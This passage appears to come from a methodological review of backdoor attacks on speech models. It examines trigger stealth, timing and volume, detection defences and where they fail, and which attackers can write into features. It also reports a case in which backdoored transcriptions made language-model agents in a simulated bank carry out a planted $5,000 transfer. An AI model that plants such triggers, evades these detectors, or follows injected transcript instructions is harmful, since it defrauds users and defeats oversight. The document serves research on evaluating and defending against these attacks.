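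Turning the clip up by 1 dB changes every cell by 0.23, so the mean change is more than four times the patch's. Yet few listeners would notice the 1 dB gain, while the burst of hiss that most closely matches the patch could be plainly audible. Mean squared error is instead larger for the patch (0.24) than for the gain (0.05). An author could therefore make either edit look stealthier by choosing the image measure.

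Measures designed for sound also give conflicting results, though they at least evaluate the audio. Ye and colleagues counted the clips that scored above 3 on UTMOS and NISQA, two automatic predictors of speech quality. Changing the speed reduced the count by 23% on UTMOS, from 974 to 751, but by only 9% on NISQA, from 925 to 845.

A listening test on files still doesn't show what people in a room would hear. The siren that Yun and colleagues played in a room was louder relative to the speech than in their files, and playback raised the sound level from roughly 60 to 80 dB. Anyone nearby would have heard the siren clearly, but it could pass for ordinary street noise. Yun and colleagues wanted this kind of stealth, which doesn't require the siren to be inaudible.

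Dahme's paper shows that some authors judge stealth without sound. Any estimate of how much pixel scores exaggerate the stealth of speech triggers in general is still an inference.

### A fixed start and a fixed volume

To reproduce a patch stamped at a fixed place on a spectrogram, an attacker must time the sound exactly. Tang and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong position only on faces, so for speech we can only estimate it. If the 64 columns of their spoken-digit images cover one second, a patch four columns wide has 61 possible starting points. A sound that starts at a random moment would start in the right column 1.6% of the time and within one column of it 4.9% of the time.

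*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* places its clicks at random positions because an outside attacker does not control how a developer slices recordings for training. The study also tests the effect of varying the volume.

With one target speaker and clicks always as loud as the average speech, the attack succeeded 97.49% of the time. When the researchers varied the click's volume by up to 3 dB either way during training, success fell to 90.31% at equal loudness and to 84.83% with a click 3 dB weaker. With five, ten or twenty target speakers, varying the volume lowered success at equal loudness by only one to two points, and with fifty it raised success by about three points. A fixed volume therefore raised success most with one target speaker, the simplest and highest-scoring setting, and made little consistent difference elsewhere.

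### Defences that fail on any sound

Evading defences designed for image patches can make an attack look more dangerous than it is. Wang and colleagues tested four existing defences and their own detector against seven audio backdoors in a speaker-recognition model. The score below, AUROC, is the probability that a defence rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

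| Defence | What it treats as suspicious | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Predictions that stay the same when other recordings are mixed in | 90.39% |
| SCALE-UP | Predictions that stay the same as the input gets louder | 50.01% |
| NEO | Unusual predictions when parts of the input are masked | 49.56% |
| TeCo | Predictions that stay unusually consistent under noise and other corruptions | 22.82% |
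| STEP | Predictions that resist mixing, or that change under mild distortion | 97.92% |

SCALE-UP fails because normalisation cancels the change in loudness. On a speaker encoder without normalisation, it scored above 98%. NEO assumes that the trigger occupies a small region, and in this test it masked random stretches of 100 ms. Wang and colleagues attribute NEO's failure to triggers that alter the entire signal, but this can't be the full explanation, because NEO also scored 50.14% on a clip of environmental sound, which they describe as a localised pattern. If the clip lasts much longer than 100 ms, every mask leaves part of it in place.

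SCALE-UP and NEO also scored about 50% on a plain sine tone, so evading either of them on such a model is no evidence that a paper's own trigger is stealthy. TeCo did worse than guessing on six attacks but scored 85.36% on the ultrasonic tone, so a defender could not fix it by reversing its decisions.

STEP mixes the input with other speech at three ratios, five times each, and applies eleven distortions such as noise, room echo and low-pass filtering. It records how often the predicted label changes and compares the pattern with that of clean recordings. A trigger that loses its effect under mild distortion can be detected this way, and would also be unreliable in a room. An attacker who uploads an undistorted file avoids the unreliability, but STEP can still detect the trigger.

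The researchers inserted all seven triggers into the audio before it entered the training pipeline, and the models took raw waveforms as input. They poisoned 20% of the training data, far more than most of the attacks in the first table need. A model learns a trigger more thoroughly from that much poisoned data, which may make the trigger easier to detect. They also tested three of the attacks in a room, making ten recordings for each combination of attack, task and recording device, 180 in total. STEP flagged every recording that activated a backdoor.

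In another test, Wang and colleagues used an attack that puts energy into a single frequency of the spectrum, which they call equivalent to a sine tone. The equivalence holds once the attacker has converted the pattern to audio. A single bright row stamped on a spectrogram is not equivalent to a sine tone, because spectral leakage spreads a real tone over several rows.

STEP works by altering audio, so it can't examine a trigger that an attacker writes directly into the features. Its experiments show that several image defences fail on sounds. It is plausible that a defence tuned on stamped spectrograms would seem more effective than it is, but these experiments don't test that.

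### Who can write into the features

The main objection to feature-space results is that an attacker who can rewrite the feature array while the model is running hardly needs a backdoor. The attacker could replace the whole array with the features of a person saying "yes", and any accurate model would answer "yes".

The objection has less force against attackers who can write features only during training. Several real arrangements give them that access.

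| Situation | Can the attacker write features in training? | Can the attacker write features in use? |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset distributed as precomputed features | Yes | No |
| Federated learning | Yes, on their own device | Only on their own device |
| Devices that send features to a server | Only if the server trains on what it receives | Yes, from their own device |
| Malicious model supplier | Yes | Only if they still control the software |

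Some datasets contain features instead of audio. For example, Google's AudioSet, a large collection of labelled sound clips, is available as precomputed embeddings. A dishonest distributor could alter such a dataset, and users would have no audio to check. But a system trained on it would still compute its own features from sound, so the attack would work only if a real sound could activate a backdoor planted through poisoned features. That combination is untested.

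In federated learning, each participant trains on their own device and shares only the resulting changes to the model. elShehaby and Matrawy cite an attack on a federated network intrusion detector, in which poisoned data planted a backdoor in the shared model. A participant in a federated speech system could similarly train on stamped features, but other people's devices would still compute their features from microphone audio.

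A feature stamp is most realistic in the device-and-server arrangement. A phone may compute MFCCs or embeddings and send only those, to save bandwidth or keep the voice private. An attacker with a modified phone can then send any array. Copying the features of a genuine command would often be simpler, but the attacker may have no recording of the person they want to impersonate, and a backdoor removes the need for one. The server has no audio to play back, so listening tests are weak evidence of stealth, and STEP cannot run. If the server also trains on the arrays it collects, the attacker can write features during both training and inference, and a digital test of the stamp measures the real threat.

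A malicious supplier can train a model on anything, including stamped features, but gains little from using stamped features because someone must later trigger the backdoor, usually through a microphone, and the supplier could just as easily have trained on sounds. Yun et al. and Krčo et al. both assume attackers who tamper with a model before others use it, and they train on audio.

Transcription services and voice-message systems accept uploaded recordings, so an attacker can control every sample without playing the audio aloud. A digital waveform test is therefore realistic, and a room test may be unnecessary. The attacker still can't stamp a trigger directly onto the features, because the service computes them itself. The service may also compress, resample or normalise the file first, and a fair test would include those steps.

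A successful upload can do serious harm because software may act on the transcript. Krčo and colleagues trained speech models to add a request for a $5,000 bank transfer when transcribing the target speaker, then passed the transcripts to language-model agents in a simulated bank. The agents made the transfer in up to 87.5% of cases. Such an attack needs to succeed only once, so even a modest success rate can matter.

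### Is a feature-space score an upper bound?

A possible defence of feature-space tests is that they give the worst case, since a real sound can do no better than a freely edited array. Pierazzi and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to support this. They measure the attacker's progress towards a target class t by

f_t(x) = max_{i≠t} h_i(x) − h_t(x)

where h_i(x) is the model's score for class i. The model chooses t when f_t(x) is negative. According to the theorem, an attacker can transform a real object so that the model chooses t only if some permitted feature change δ makes f_t(x + δ) negative. The reason is straightforward. If a transformed object succeeds, it has features of its own, and the difference between those and x is such a δ.

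A second theorem shows that a real attack exists if a successful δ exists and the attacker can realise every permitted δ with a valid real object. Images come close to meeting the second condition because an attacker can change each pixel independently. Spectrograms do not, because most edited arrays are not the spectrogram of any sound.

The necessary condition does apply to a finished backdoored model, because its weights are fixed and the proof doesn't depend on how they were trained. If a sound activates the backdoor, writing that sound's features into the model activates it too. So for any one model and recording, the best possible feature edit activates the backdoor at least as well as the best sound.

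But a published score measures one particular stamp, which may be much less effective than the best possible edit. The theorem also requires the permitted changes to include every change a valid sound can make. Confining the trigger to a 4 × 4 patch of cells breaks this requirement, because a real sound also changes cells outside the patch. A cough could therefore work as a trigger even if no 4 × 4 patch did.

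The bound also applies to one recording at a time, while attack success rates are measured with the same trigger on many recordings. A siren changes each recording's log-mel values differently, depending on the speech it is mixed with. Pierazzi and colleagues make a similar point about software, where adding the same code to two programs can produce different side effects. No fixed stamp can reproduce all of the siren's changes, so even the best one may do worse than the siren.

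Training on the trigger causes a larger problem. Pierazzi and colleagues' theorem is for evasion attacks, in which the features and the real object go to the same model. Stamping a trigger onto the training features produces a different model from mixing a sound into the training audio, and the theorem does not rank the two models. The mixed results for the pixel pattern and the noise clip in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* fit this, although the pattern may have been converted to audio first.

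The bound does hold if the attacker can write any feature array, both in training and in use. That attacker can copy the features of any sound another attacker might play, so their best result is at least as good. But they can also insert the features of the target word itself, which succeeds without any backdoor. The bound is therefore close to 100% for any accurate model and can't be used to judge the danger from sounds.

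If the same model is tested on a stamp and on the sound made from that stamp, the sound will probably do worse. For the linear detector described earlier, it can never do better. In the evasion setting, Pierazzi and colleagues note that an attack with the highest possible confidence in feature space cannot gain confidence when it becomes a real object, whereas side effects can help or hurt an attack with low confidence. A backdoor that responds very strongly to its stamp is probably closer to the high-confidence case, so the stamp's score is a reasonable guess at the highest score the sound can reach on that model. A model trained on the sound could exceed that score.

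### A disputed classification

Even when every trigger enters as audio, researchers disagree about which attacks are physically possible. Yun and colleagues say that some earlier triggers are not physically realizable because the attacker has to synchronise them with the speech. Their example is the ultrasonic tone of Koffas and colleagues, which has to start at the beginning of the recording. But the same tone activated a backdoor on a phone when played aloud in silence.

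Yun and colleagues also call pitch changes, voice conversion and guitar effects impractical because the attacker must know the background audio or fully control the input. That follows from their scenario, in which a user talks to a phone or a cash machine while the attacker plays a sound nearby. Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker is the speaker, who can easily use a trigger that changes the whole recording, for example by recording a sentence, slowing it down and playing it to the microphone. The 90% success rate in the conference room suggests that this works.

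One of the listed works reports no physical-world experiments, according to a footnote to the table, which leaves open whether its attack would work there. The label "physically realizable" therefore covers at least three questions: whether any sound carries the trigger, whether the attacker can produce that sound in the intended situation, and whether someone has tried. The first is most pressing for feature stamps, but a paper needs to answer all three.

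### What a paper should report

1. The point where the trigger enters in training and in use, and whether the model's own front end computed the features from triggered audio.
2. For a trigger designed in features, the attack success rate on the stamped array and on features recomputed from audio, using the same model.
3. The share of recordings without a trigger that get the target label after the same conversion or playback, on the backdoored model and on a clean one.
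4. The file format, sampling rate and bit depth, and any compression or normalisation before the front end.
5. Success at random starting times and over a range of volumes.
6. For room tests, the distances, the levels of speech and trigger at the microphone, the number of recordings, and whether people spoke live.
7. Listening tests at the volume that the attack uses.
8. For every defence that the attack evades, the result of the same defence on a simple trigger such as a sine tone.
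9. Audio samples or working code, because a published formula may not describe the sound, as with the pitch trigger of *PBSM*.
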